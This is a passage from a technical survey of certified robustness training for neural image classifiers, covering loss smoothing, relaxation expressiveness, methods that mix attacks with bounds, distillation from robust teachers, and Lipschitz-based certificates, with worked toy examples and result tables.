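Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations directly, but no variant they generated outperformed IBP. Making CROWN always use the lower line y ≥ z removed the switching but introduced a new jump at u = 0. A further change removed that jump but made the bounds much looser. Both versions did worse than the original CROWN.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues left the relaxations alone and smoothed the loss. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at weights θ by its average over nearby weights:

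L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

The average has no jumps even if L does, and it makes local minima shallower. Balauca and colleagues prove that the average is infinitely differentiable if L does not grow too fast. The noise scale σ must be neither too small nor too large. On a small convolutional network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that no useful minimum remained.

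Nobody can compute this average exactly, so they tried two approximations. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at pairs of points θ + e and θ − e and moves towards the side where it is lower. It uses values of the loss instead of derivatives, so it takes the jumps into account. The table compares it with ordinary gradient training on a three-layer network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. A complete verifier checked all the networks, so no method gained from training on the same bounds used to evaluate it.

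| Certified accuracy (%) | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

With PGPE, CROWN outperforms IBP in all four settings. Part of this reversal comes from IBP getting worse, probably because PGPE is a weak optimiser. With 256 evaluations per step, it explores only 128 directions among thousands of weights. It is fairer to compare CROWN trained with PGPE to IBP with ordinary training, and in that comparison CROWN does better at the two small radii and worse at the two large ones.

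PGPE also takes a great deal of compute. In one MNIST experiment, increasing the number of evaluations from 64 to 1,024 raised the compute used from 88 to 1,192 GPU-hours and certified accuracy from 94.1% to 94.5%. These runs started from an adversarially trained network that already had a certified accuracy of 94.0%.

Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) needs up to 40 times less compute. It computes ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights and averages them. But the gradient of a function with jumps doesn't reflect the jumps, and averaging gradients doesn't recover that information, so the theorem about the smoothed loss does not apply to RGS. RGS still did slightly better than PGPE on the small MNIST network at 0.1, and it certified 41.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, against PGPE's 39.0%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that PGPE had not trained for long enough.

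RGS made it possible to train CNN5, a five-layer network with 281,000 weights, on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP in the table is a leading method that combines IBP bounds with attacks.

| Training of CNN5 | Clean, 2/255 (%) | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Clean, 8/255 (%) | Certified, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.9 | 45.4 | 41.1 | 29.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 67.0 | 53.8 | 44.5 | 29.6 |
| CROWN | 65.4 | 53.2 | not reported | not reported |
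| CROWN with RGS | 67.9 | 54.9 | 40.1 | 25.3 |
| CROWN with RGS, starting from the IBP network | not reported | not reported | 41.7 | 29.3 |

CROWN with RGS is the best method here at 2/255. However, CROWN without smoothing already certifies almost eight points more than IBP, so the paradox did not occur on this network at this radius. Jovanović and colleagues had tested only large radii. Even in 2018, the best certified accuracy at 2/255 came from a relaxation tighter than IBP. The paradox seems much more likely to be specific to large radii than to hold generally.

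Smoothing did not close the gap at 8/255. CROWN with RGS ended almost four points below IBP, and starting from the finished IBP network raised that network's certified accuracy by only 0.1 points. Balauca and colleagues think that a large ball makes many more neurons unstable, so the network needs a stronger push towards simplicity than CROWN bounds provide. If so, the looseness of IBP is useful because it penalises networks that would be hard to verify. That would agree with the finding that tight IBP boxes help at 8/255 but not at 2/255. Optimisation difficulties would then explain only part of the result, and Balauca and colleagues leave open whether other factors contribute.

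Training time limits the gains at small radii. CROWN with RGS needs about 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch for CNN5 on CIFAR-10, or roughly 350 for the full 160 epochs. On the same type of graphics card, IBP takes one hour in total and MTL-IBP a little over three. Smoothing only doubles the training time, and the CROWN bounds account for the rest of the increase. CNN-7 was too large to train this way. The largest network trained with CROWN and RGS on CIFAR-10, with 1.25 million weights, reached 59.3% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP at the same size and 63.2% for MTL-IBP on CNN-7. For the same computing budget, a larger network with looser bounds is the better choice. In 2026, De Palma still attributed the success of the loosest relaxations to their smoothness and continuity.

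### What each relaxation can represent

Theory might show whether loose bounds impose a limit that no optimiser can overcome. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, summarise three earlier results that seem to point in different directions:

- Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous piecewise linear function and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds accurate to within that tolerance.
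- Mirman, Baader and Vechev later proved that for some such functions, IBP gives inexact bounds on every finite ReLU network that computes the function exactly.
- Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that even the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs.

IBP and the triangle relaxation both give loose bounds for the maximum function. On inputs between 0 and 1, the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes max(x₁, x₂), which never exceeds 1. IBP adds the two terms' separate maxima and gets 2. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. According to the 2024 theorem, no rewriting of the network makes the triangle bounds exact on every input box.

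The 2020 result is consistent with the other two because it guarantees approximate bounds, while they rule out exact ones. Approximate bounds can be enough for a certificate. If the ideal margin stays above 0.1 throughout a ball, a network whose IBP lower bound is within 0.05 of that margin's minimum is certified there. Intervals are therefore sufficient in principle for robust classification. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable network exists, not that it is small or that training will find it. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the certified accuracy obtained in practice is far below this theoretical limit.

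Multi-neuron relaxations are tighter still, because they constrain several ReLUs jointly. In the example of the maximum, a joint constraint can use ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact upper bound of 1. Mao and colleagues proved that no number of such constraints makes a convex relaxation complete. Their argument also works on the toy network's hidden units. As x runs from −1 to 1, the pair (h₁, h₂) moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and then to (1, 0). Any convex region that contains this path also contains (0.5, 0.5), which no input reaches. Suppose the next layers compute |h₁ − 0.5| + |h₂ − 0.5|. The true minimum is 0.5, but a relaxation that handles one layer at a time gives a lower bound of at most 0, however many neurons it constrains jointly. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

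Constraints that span several layers do not solve the problem either, because only a relaxation over the whole network at once is exact. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues build a network on which a relaxation covering that fraction at a time is inexact. They insert layers that only copy their inputs, until the two parts that matter are too far apart for any single constraint to link them.

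These failures concern particular networks, and a different network can often compute the same function. Mao and colleagues also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The triangle relaxation lacks this property. Their construction appends layers that clip the output to its true range, so building the network requires already knowing the exact bounds. Their branch-and-bound result is closer to practice. With the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, the worst-case number of subproblems is never higher than with single-neuron bounds, and in one example it is exponentially lower, though each subproblem takes far more computation.

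Researchers already use multi-neuron relaxations to verify networks after certified training, but not yet to train them. Mao and colleagues suggest that training on these relaxations may work better, because they can represent more functions exactly. Results with CROWN and hBox give reason to doubt this, since both can represent good solutions that gradient descent fails to find. PGPE could train networks on multi-neuron bounds without differentiating them, but it needs so much computation that the experiment would be limited to very small networks.

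## Combining attacks with bounds, and training for complete verifiers

A verifier can take minutes per image to check a trained network, while a training procedure has only milliseconds. Most of the best results for ReLU networks since 2020 come from methods that exploit this difference. These methods train on a loss between the attack's lower bound and IBP's upper bound, then use branch-and-bound to verify the trained network.

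Such a loss is usually not an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, so a low value does not prove robustness, even on the training images. This is not a problem, because the certificate comes from the verifier, which is sound regardless of how the network was trained. Training only has to produce a network that is accurate, robust and easy enough to verify.

In the toy network, with margin m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, PGD finds the true worst margin of 0.5. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5, so IBP training reduces the output weights w from 1 to below 0.75. This loses accuracy without helping a verifier that can split, because a single split at x = 0 lets plain IBP prove the margin of 0.5 with the original weights. Training must still tighten the bounds somewhat, because the attack loss alone leaves too many unstable neurons for any verifier to split.

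### Attacks on hidden layers

COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) runs the attack on hidden values rather than in the input ball. It bounds the outputs of the first layers with the DeepZ relaxation, then searches the resulting region for the point that gives the remaining layers the highest loss. It trains those layers on that point and repeats the procedure one layer deeper. The attack may find a combination of hidden values that no input produces, so the loss can exceed the true worst case. In the toy network the loss does not exceed it, because the DeepZ region keeps h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 and the worst point in that region has a margin of 0.5. In IBP's box, the same attack would find (1, 1), with a margin of −0.5.

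COLT does well at 2/255 and badly at 8/255, and its training in stages is slow and complicated. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, proposed a simpler method, IBP-R, that trains significantly faster. It runs an ordinary attack, though over a larger ball than the one to be certified, and adds a penalty:

L = ℓ(scores at the attack's point) + λ · (sum of u·|l| over all unstable neurons)

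Here l and u are the IBP bounds on a neuron's input, and u·|l| is twice the area of its triangle relaxation. The penalty shrinks the gap between the network and the relaxation the verifier will use. Both hidden units of the toy network have l = −1 and u = 1, so the sum is 2. IBP training would shrink the output weights first, but that would not change this sum. IBP-R matches COLT at 2/255 and has the same weakness at 8/255.

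*TAPS* (2023) returned to attacks on hidden layers, using IBP boxes instead of DeepZ regions. It cuts the network in two, propagates a box through the first part, and runs PGD inside that box on the second part. Melis and colleagues explain that IBP overestimates the loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. If the toy network is cut after the hidden units, the second part is linear and PGD finds the exact corner (1, 1). PGD then has no error to offset IBP's, and the margin is −0.5 again. TAPS can only improve on IBP when the second part contains nonlinear layers.

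Training both parts together requires a gradient that runs from the attack's point back to the edges of the box. For each coordinate, *TAPS* passes this gradient only to the nearer edge and shrinks it to zero as the point approaches the middle. If an edge received a gradient only when the point lay exactly on it, a tiny shift of the point could switch the gradient off. Dividing the gradient between the two edges in proportion to distance avoids this, but a point close to the lower edge would then still move the upper one.

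### Small boxes around attack points

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) keeps IBP for the whole network and shrinks the input box instead. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, compute the loss for an image x in three steps:

1. Run PGD in the ball of radius ε to find a point with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ and move the point just far enough towards x that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ball.
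3. Propagate this small box with IBP and compute the loss on its worst-case scores.

The radius τ is unrelated to the tightness τ of the earlier section. The method reduces to adversarial training at τ = 0 and to IBP at τ = ε.

In the toy network ε = 1, and PGD ends at x = 1 or, by symmetry, at −1. With τ = 0.4, the centre moves from 1 to 0.6 and the box is [0.2, 1]. In this box h₁ lies between 0.2 and 1 and h₂ is 0, so IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5. This is the true minimum over the whole ball, though the box covers only 40% of it. Once τ exceeds 0.5, the box includes negative inputs and each unit can be positive. The bound is then 1.5 − 2τ, which falls to −0.5, the IBP bound for the whole ball, at τ = 1.

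Small boxes have the same advantage in real networks. Most linear and convolutional layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100, whatever its size, but the effect of a ReLU depends on the size. If a unit's input interval is centred on −0.5 and has a radius of 0.4, the whole interval is negative and the output has no width. If the radius is 1, the interval reaches 0.5 and the output has a radius of 0.25. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius grows faster than in proportion to the input radius whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones, and they observed this imbalance in trained networks. Over several layers the growth looked exponential. A modest cut in τ therefore removes much of the pressure IBP puts on the weights.

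They also checked whether this pressure conflicts with accuracy by comparing the gradient of each robust loss with that of the ordinary loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with τ at 5% of ε.

Another experiment shows how much certified accuracy can depend on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained networks with τ between 1.25% and 100% of ε and certified each with interval bounds, the tighter DeepPoly relaxation, and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. At 100%, which is IBP training, the choice of verifier made little difference. As τ shrank, clean accuracy rose, but the share certified with interval bounds fell quickly, even though training had used them. The share certified with DeepPoly fell more slowly. Only MN-BaB certified a larger share at first, and that share also fell once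 the boxes became too small. The extra accuracy seems to rely on interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB, the strongest of the three verifiers, can capture.

### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argued that how a method combines attacks and bounds matters less than whether the balance between them can be adjusted. They call a loss expressive if it moves continuously from the attack loss to the bound-based loss, without ever decreasing, as a single parameter α increases from 0 to 1. SABR's loss is expressive, with α = τ/ε, but IBP-R's is not, because no value of λ turns it into the IBP loss.

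To support the claim, they built three expressive losses that are about as simple as possible. Let m_adv be the margins at the point found by the attack, one for each rival class, let m_IBP be the lower bounds on the margins from IBP, and let ℓ be the cross-entropy loss as a function of the margins.

CC-IBP: L = ℓ( (1 − α)·m_adv + α·m_IBP )

MTL-IBP: L = (1 − α)·ℓ(m_adv) + α·ℓ(m_IBP)

Exp-IBP: L = ℓ(m_adv)^(1−α) · ℓ(m_IBP)^α

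CC-IBP averages the margins, MTL-IBP the losses, and Exp-IBP the logarithms of the losses. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). In the toy network m_adv = 0.5 and m_IBP = −0.5, so with α = 0.3 CC-IBP works with a margin of 0.7 · 0.5 − 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.2. The losses are:

| Training method | Loss on the toy network |
|---|---|
| Attack alone (here also the true worst loss) | 0.474 |
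| SABR, τ = 0.4 | 0.474 |
| Exp-IBP, α = 0.3 | 0.588 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.3 | 0.598 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.3 | 0.624 |
| IBP alone | 0.974 |

For cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never below that of either of the other two mixtures at the same α. The mixtures also change how training affects the weights. With output weights w, the CC-IBP margin is 1.5 − 1.3w, which stays positive up to w ≈ 1.15, while the IBP margin stays positive only up to w = 0.75.

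The best α depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was around 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, it was about 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, while Exp-IBP worked well only in a narrow range around 0.1. Weights this small still have an effect because interval bounds on a lightly regularised network are so wide. If IBP gives a margin of −200, α = 0.01 lowers the margin in the CC-IBP loss by 2. The dependence on radius is consistent with branch-and-bound being less effective in a large ball, where training has to do more to make the network verifiable.

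The table lists CIFAR-10 percentages from the methods' own papers or early comparisons. STAPS is TAPS with SABR's small input box. The last two rows are distillation methods from 2026, described below.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2021 version) | 66.8 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| COLT | 78.4 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 27.5 |
| IBP-R | 78.2 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
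| SABR | 79.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| STAPS | 79.8 | 63.0 | 52.8 | 34.7 |
| CC-IBP | 80.1 | 63.8 | 53.7 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 35.4 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.6 | 61.7 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

At 2/255, mixing attacks with bounds raised certified accuracy by about ten points and clean accuracy by more. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by a few points and left certified accuracy close to IBP's. The gains were larger on TinyImageNet at 1/255, where CC-IBP reached 38.6% clean and 26.4% certified accuracy, up from 29.0% and 22.2% for STAPS. The best certified accuracy there is now 28.2%, from AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 (ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels), the three losses beat earlier certified results even without a complete verifier, so branch-and-bound doesn't account for the whole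 improvement.

De Palma and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, as most of the field does, which slightly inflates every row of results. Their main point still holds, because SABR performed about as well as their own losses when they tuned it as carefully. Under equal tuning, Kaulen and colleagues found that SABR was generally stronger at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at certified accuracy.

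But expressivity is not sufficient. Fan and Li had already trained on the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.5 in 2021, as a baseline in a staged procedure like COLT's. Interval bounds certified their network on 26.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues got 34.6% with the same α. They attribute the difference to dropping the stages and to using the initialisation and penalties that Shi and colleagues introduced for IBP.

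### Does the loss have to be accurate?

SABR and TAPS were justified as better estimates of the worst loss in the ball. De Palma and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They approximated the worst loss with the upper bound that branch-and-bound reached in 15 seconds on each score difference, and compared this approximation with the training losses of CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR for a range of α.

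The α with the best combination of clean and verified loss was not the α that estimated the verified loss best. The best-performing training losses were above the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is more certain, because the branch-and-bound loss is at or above the true worst-case loss, so a training loss above it must be an overestimate. At 8/255, a training loss below the branch-and-bound loss could still be close to the true worst-case loss. It seems better to think of α as setting the strength of a regulariser, whose right value depends on the verifier, than as correcting an estimate.

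Other settings have a similar effect. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP runs its attack over a ball 2.1 times as large as the one being certified, so the loss it finds, nominally a lower bound, may exceed the worst loss in the certified ball. SABR shrinks the widths of its boxes by a constant factor before each activation, and Kaulen and colleagues note that this gradually shifts the emphasis towards the attack.

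### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

An adversarially trained network is more accurate than a certified one, both on clean images and under attack. Two papers from 2026 use adversarially trained networks as teachers in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs or internal values as well as learning the labels. In both papers, the teacher and student have the same architecture, CNN-7.

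De Palma has the student imitate the teacher's features, meaning the values that enter the last linear layer. If h(x′) are the student's features on a perturbed image and t(x) the teacher's on the clean one, the ideal loss would be the largest squared distance between them:

max over x′ in B(x) of ‖h(x′) − t(x)‖²

This is as intractable as the worst classification loss, and the same mixture replaces it. Let h_low and h_high be the IBP bounds on the student's features and x_adv the attack's point. Then

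low = (1 − α)·h(x_adv) + α·h_low

high = (1 − α)·h(x_adv) + α·h_high

R = sum over features i of max{ (low_i − t_i)², (high_i − t_i)² }

At α = 0, R is the distance at the attack's point, and at α = 1 it is an upper bound on the worst distance. Suppose the toy network's features are (h₁, h₂) and a teacher's features at x = 0 are (0, 0). The attack's point x = 1 has the features (1, 0), so R is 1 at α = 0, 1 + 0.3² = 1.09 at α = 0.3, and 2 at α = 1. The full method, CC-Dist, adds R to the CC-IBP loss with a fixed weight of 5 divided by the number of features, and uses the same α in both terms.

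De Palma trained six networks per setting with and without the teacher. The table gives mean percentages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 63.51 ± 0.25 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 34.89 ± 0.39 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
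| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 ± 0.40 | 43.86 ± 0.21 | 26.45 ± 0.24 | 27.61 ± 0.21 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 ± 0.95 | 28.62 ± 0.94 | 13.56 ± 0.15 | 14.12 ± 0.19 |

Clean accuracy improves in every setting. Certified accuracy improves by about a point or less at the small radii, and at 8/255 the difference is well within the noise. Adding teachers to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R at the small radii also improves clean accuracy, by 1.4 to 3.1 points, but the certified gain is larger than the uncertainty only for MTL-IBP.

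The teacher has to be robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student of an ordinarily trained teacher reached nearly the same clean accuracy, 81.5%, but its certified accuracy was only 62.5%, lower than with no teacher. A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, a residual network with higher clean and robust accuracy than the usual teacher produced a student that was worse on both measures.

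Melis and colleagues published a simpler scheme, AD-CERT, in June 2026. It leaves the features alone and keeps the teacher out of the bounds entirely. The student's class probabilities at the attack's point have to match the teacher's probabilities on the clean image:

L = (1 − α) · KL( teacher at x ‖ student at x_adv ) + α · (IBP loss)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Up to a constant, the first term is ordinary adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. With the label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but with the teacher's probabilities it is lowest at a finite margin. For example, if the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a rival 0.1, the loss is lowest when the student's scores for the two classes differ by ln 8, or about 2.1. AD-CERT is not expressive in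 the strict sense, because its value at α = 0 is no longer the attack loss.

AD-CERT's best runs reached certified accuracies of 65.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 28.2% on TinyImageNet. These are the highest figures for ReLU networks in the comparison, though SortNet, an architecture built for ℓ∞ robustness, certifies 40.4% at 8/255. AD-CERT's clean accuracies are lower than CC-Dist's, by 3.7 points on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist in one code library with the same teacher and verifier. The last column adds the means De Palma reported for CC-Dist.

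| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | AD-CERT, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified | CC-Dist certified, De Palma's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2 / 65.2 | 81.0 / 59.8 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.5 / 35.6 | 54.3 / 34.6 | 35.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.4 / 27.7 | 43.8 / 23.6 | 27.6 |

In the shared setup, AD-CERT certifies up to 5.4 points more than CC-Dist. But at the two small radii, CC-Dist does over four points worse in this setup than in De Palma's results. Against De Palma's figures, AD-CERT's advantage is below one point everywhere and disappears on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues concede that more tuning and other teachers might narrow the gap. They suggest that CC-Dist regularises the network too much, but its higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy are more typical of too little regularisation. The safest reading is that robust teachers help,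 and that imitating their probabilities favours certification while imitating their features favours clean accuracy.

### Making the verifier's work easier

The methods so far help the verifier indirectly, by tightening bounds. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) aimed to reduce its workload directly. They found that verification time depends largely on sparsity (the share of weights that are zero) and on the number of ReLUs that keep the same state throughout the ball. Greater sparsity alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and encouraging stable ReLUs then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Both changes work with many training procedures and verifiers.

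A ReLU with input bounds l and u is unstable exactly when l·u is negative. Counting such neurons gives no useful gradient, so a training loss needs a smooth substitute, such as

−tanh(1 + l·u)

summed over the neurons. It is close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron and close to +1 for a very unstable one, and a unit of the toy network, with l = −1 and u = 1, contributes 0. This penalty levels off for neurons with very wide bounds and hardly pushes on them. IBP-R's u·|l| pushes hardest on exactly those neurons and ignores the stable ones.

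Sparsity usually comes from ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a small multiple of the sum of all absolute weights to the loss and drives many weights to zero. A zero weight contributes nothing to a neuron's interval and removes a term from the verifier's problem. Most methods that combine attacks with bounds use ℓ1 regularisation. De Palma's experiments suggest that it is partly interchangeable with interval bounds. CC-IBP needed an ℓ1 penalty at 2/255, where α was 0.01, but not at 8/255, where α was 0.5.

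An ℓ1 penalty may make networks easier to certify even when training uses no bounds. Branch-and-bound certified 17.4% of the first 500 TinyImageNet images for the adversarially trained teacher, and none for the ImageNet64 teacher at the same radius. The TinyImageNet teacher had an ℓ1 penalty ten times as strong, but the datasets and the length of training also differed, so the penalty may not fully explain the gap.

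Müller and colleagues measured neuron stability on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using interval bounds, which overstate the number of unstable neurons. The table gives averages over all layers and test images.

| Training | Active on the image itself (%) | Unstable in the ball (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2 | 1.2 |
| SABR | 35.9 | 3.7 |
| PGD | 36.5 | 65.5 |

For every 1,000 ReLUs, a verifier would have to handle about 12 unstable ones after IBP training, 37 after SABR and 655 after adversarial training. IBP leaves fewer unstable ReLUs than SABR, but its clean accuracy at this radius was 67%, compared with 79% for SABR. SABR has almost as many active neurons as adversarial training, so training can remove most of the instability without switching neurons off. Branch-and-bound can handle the remaining unstable neurons, but it needs a lot of computing time. De Palma measured the time on one graphics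 card, with a limit of ten minutes per image. The verification times are extrapolated from 500 images to the whole test set, and the training times for CC-Dist include training the teacher.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training, CC-IBP | Training, CC-Dist | Verification, CC-IBP | Verification, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4.4 hours | 5.1 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 hours | 5.2 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.0 hours |
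| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 15 hours | 25 hours | 45 hours | 77 hours |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 86 hours | 120 hours | 217 hours | 336 hours |

At the small radii, verifying the network takes longer than training it. Verification is about ten times faster at 8/255 than at 2/255, because training with a heavily weighted IBP loss makes the network much easier to verify. Using the teacher improves accuracy but makes verification take 50% to 75% longer. Averaged over the test set, verifying a CC-Dist network takes about 11 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at 2/255 and 28 seconds per TinyImageNet image. De Palma acknowledges that this is too slow to certify each new input in real time.

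### Branch-and-bound during training

If the verifier will split the problem anyway, training could use the split bounds too. On the toy network, this removes the whole conflict between IBP and accuracy. With the ball split at x = 0, the worst interval bound over the two halves is exact, at 1.5 − w instead of 1.5 − 2w, and training on it no longer pushes w below 0.75.

This is infeasible for images. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Image verifiers split on ReLU states instead, but that still takes seconds or minutes per image, and training visits every image more than a hundred times.

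Control problems are better suited to it, because the state of a simple machine may consist of only a few numbers, such as positions, angles and speeds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) concerns neural controllers that have to bring a system back to a target state. The usual proof of this uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step of the controlled system lowers V, the system can't wander off or circle for ever. So the condition to prove is

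V(next state) − V(state) < 0

for every state in a region around the target other than the target itself.

The proof has to cover the whole region rather than a small ball around each test image, and a single interval bound over the region would be far too loose. Splitting the region into boxes tightens the bounds. The boxes can then serve as the training set, with further splits only where the bounds are still too loose. If every direction needs splitting, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the approach depends on having few state variables.

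## Certificates from a known Lipschitz constant

The methods so far compute new bounds for every input and radius. A Lipschitz constant bounds the network's sensitivity everywhere at once. A function F that maps an image to its class scores is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′

so a perturbation of length ε moves the vector of scores by at most Lε. When L is known, the scores for an image are all that its certificate requires.

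### From sensitivity to a radius

Suppose a perturbation changes the top score by a and a rival's score by b. The Lipschitz condition requires a² + b² ≤ (Lε)². The margin shrinks most when the top score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount, Lε/√2 each, which lowers the margin by √2·Lε. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this argument to prove that the prediction cannot change within the radius

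r = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

For example, if L = 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.2, then r = 0.8/1.414 ≈ 0.566. This covers the standard radius of 108/255 (about 0.42) but not a radius of 1, which would need a margin of 1.414. With L = 10, the same scores would give a certified radius of only 0.057.

The network already computes the scores to classify the image, so the certificate adds only a subtraction and a division. L takes longer to compute, but it only needs to be computed once, after training.

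The same argument works in other norms. For ℓ∞ the factor √2 becomes 2, but the usual ways of bounding L are loose there, and ℓ∞ certificates of this kind need special architectures.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

A network composes its layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of theirs. For a linear layer with weights W, the constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of W and the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Biases do not affect the constant, and ReLU has a constant of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves similar rules for other ways of combining functions. The constant of a sum of two functions is at most the sum of their constants, so a residual block x + g(x) has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g. Standard attention layers have no finite constant, so these rules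 give no finite bound for ordinary transformers.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard. The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to compute but can be far too large. In the toy network, the first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has a spectral norm of √2. The output weights also have a norm of √2, so the product is 2. The margin is 1.5 − |x|, so its exact constant is only 1. At x = 0 and radius 1, the product bound allows the margin to fall from 1.5 to −0.5, as IBP does and for the same reason.

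These errors multiply over many layers. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a product bound of 12 million for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. With that value of L, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than a millionth.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the sources of slack in the certificate for a small image classifier. The product bound was about 40 times the largest slope they could find. Using the slope near each image instead of the global constant would have increased the certified radius by only another 13%, and the smallest perturbation an attack found was still 1.8 times that radius. A better certificate therefore depends mostly on bringing the product bound closer to the true constant.

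### Computing and limiting spectral norms

Power iteration estimates a spectral norm without a full matrix decomposition. It starts with a random vector u of length 1 and repeats

u ← WᵀWu, rescaled to length 1

Each iteration turns u further towards the direction that W stretches most, so ‖Wu‖ approaches ‖W‖. For example, if W doubles one of two coordinates and leaves the other unchanged, starting from equal coordinates gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. Weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per training step is usually enough if it starts from the previous step's u. For a convolution, Tsuzuku and colleagues compute Wu by passing u through the layer as if it were an extra image in the batch.

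These estimates approach the true norm from below, which is dangerous in a certificate because the radius is too large if L is too small. Leino and colleagues therefore use quick estimates during training and run the iteration to convergence afterwards. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error bound that fails with a probability below 10⁻¹² when they start from 128 random vectors. The more recent Gram iteration approaches the norm from above.

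Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who formally verified a certifier of this kind in 2025, found exploitable errors in the reference code of Leino and colleagues. The theorem was correct, but the code did not compute what the theorem assumes. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

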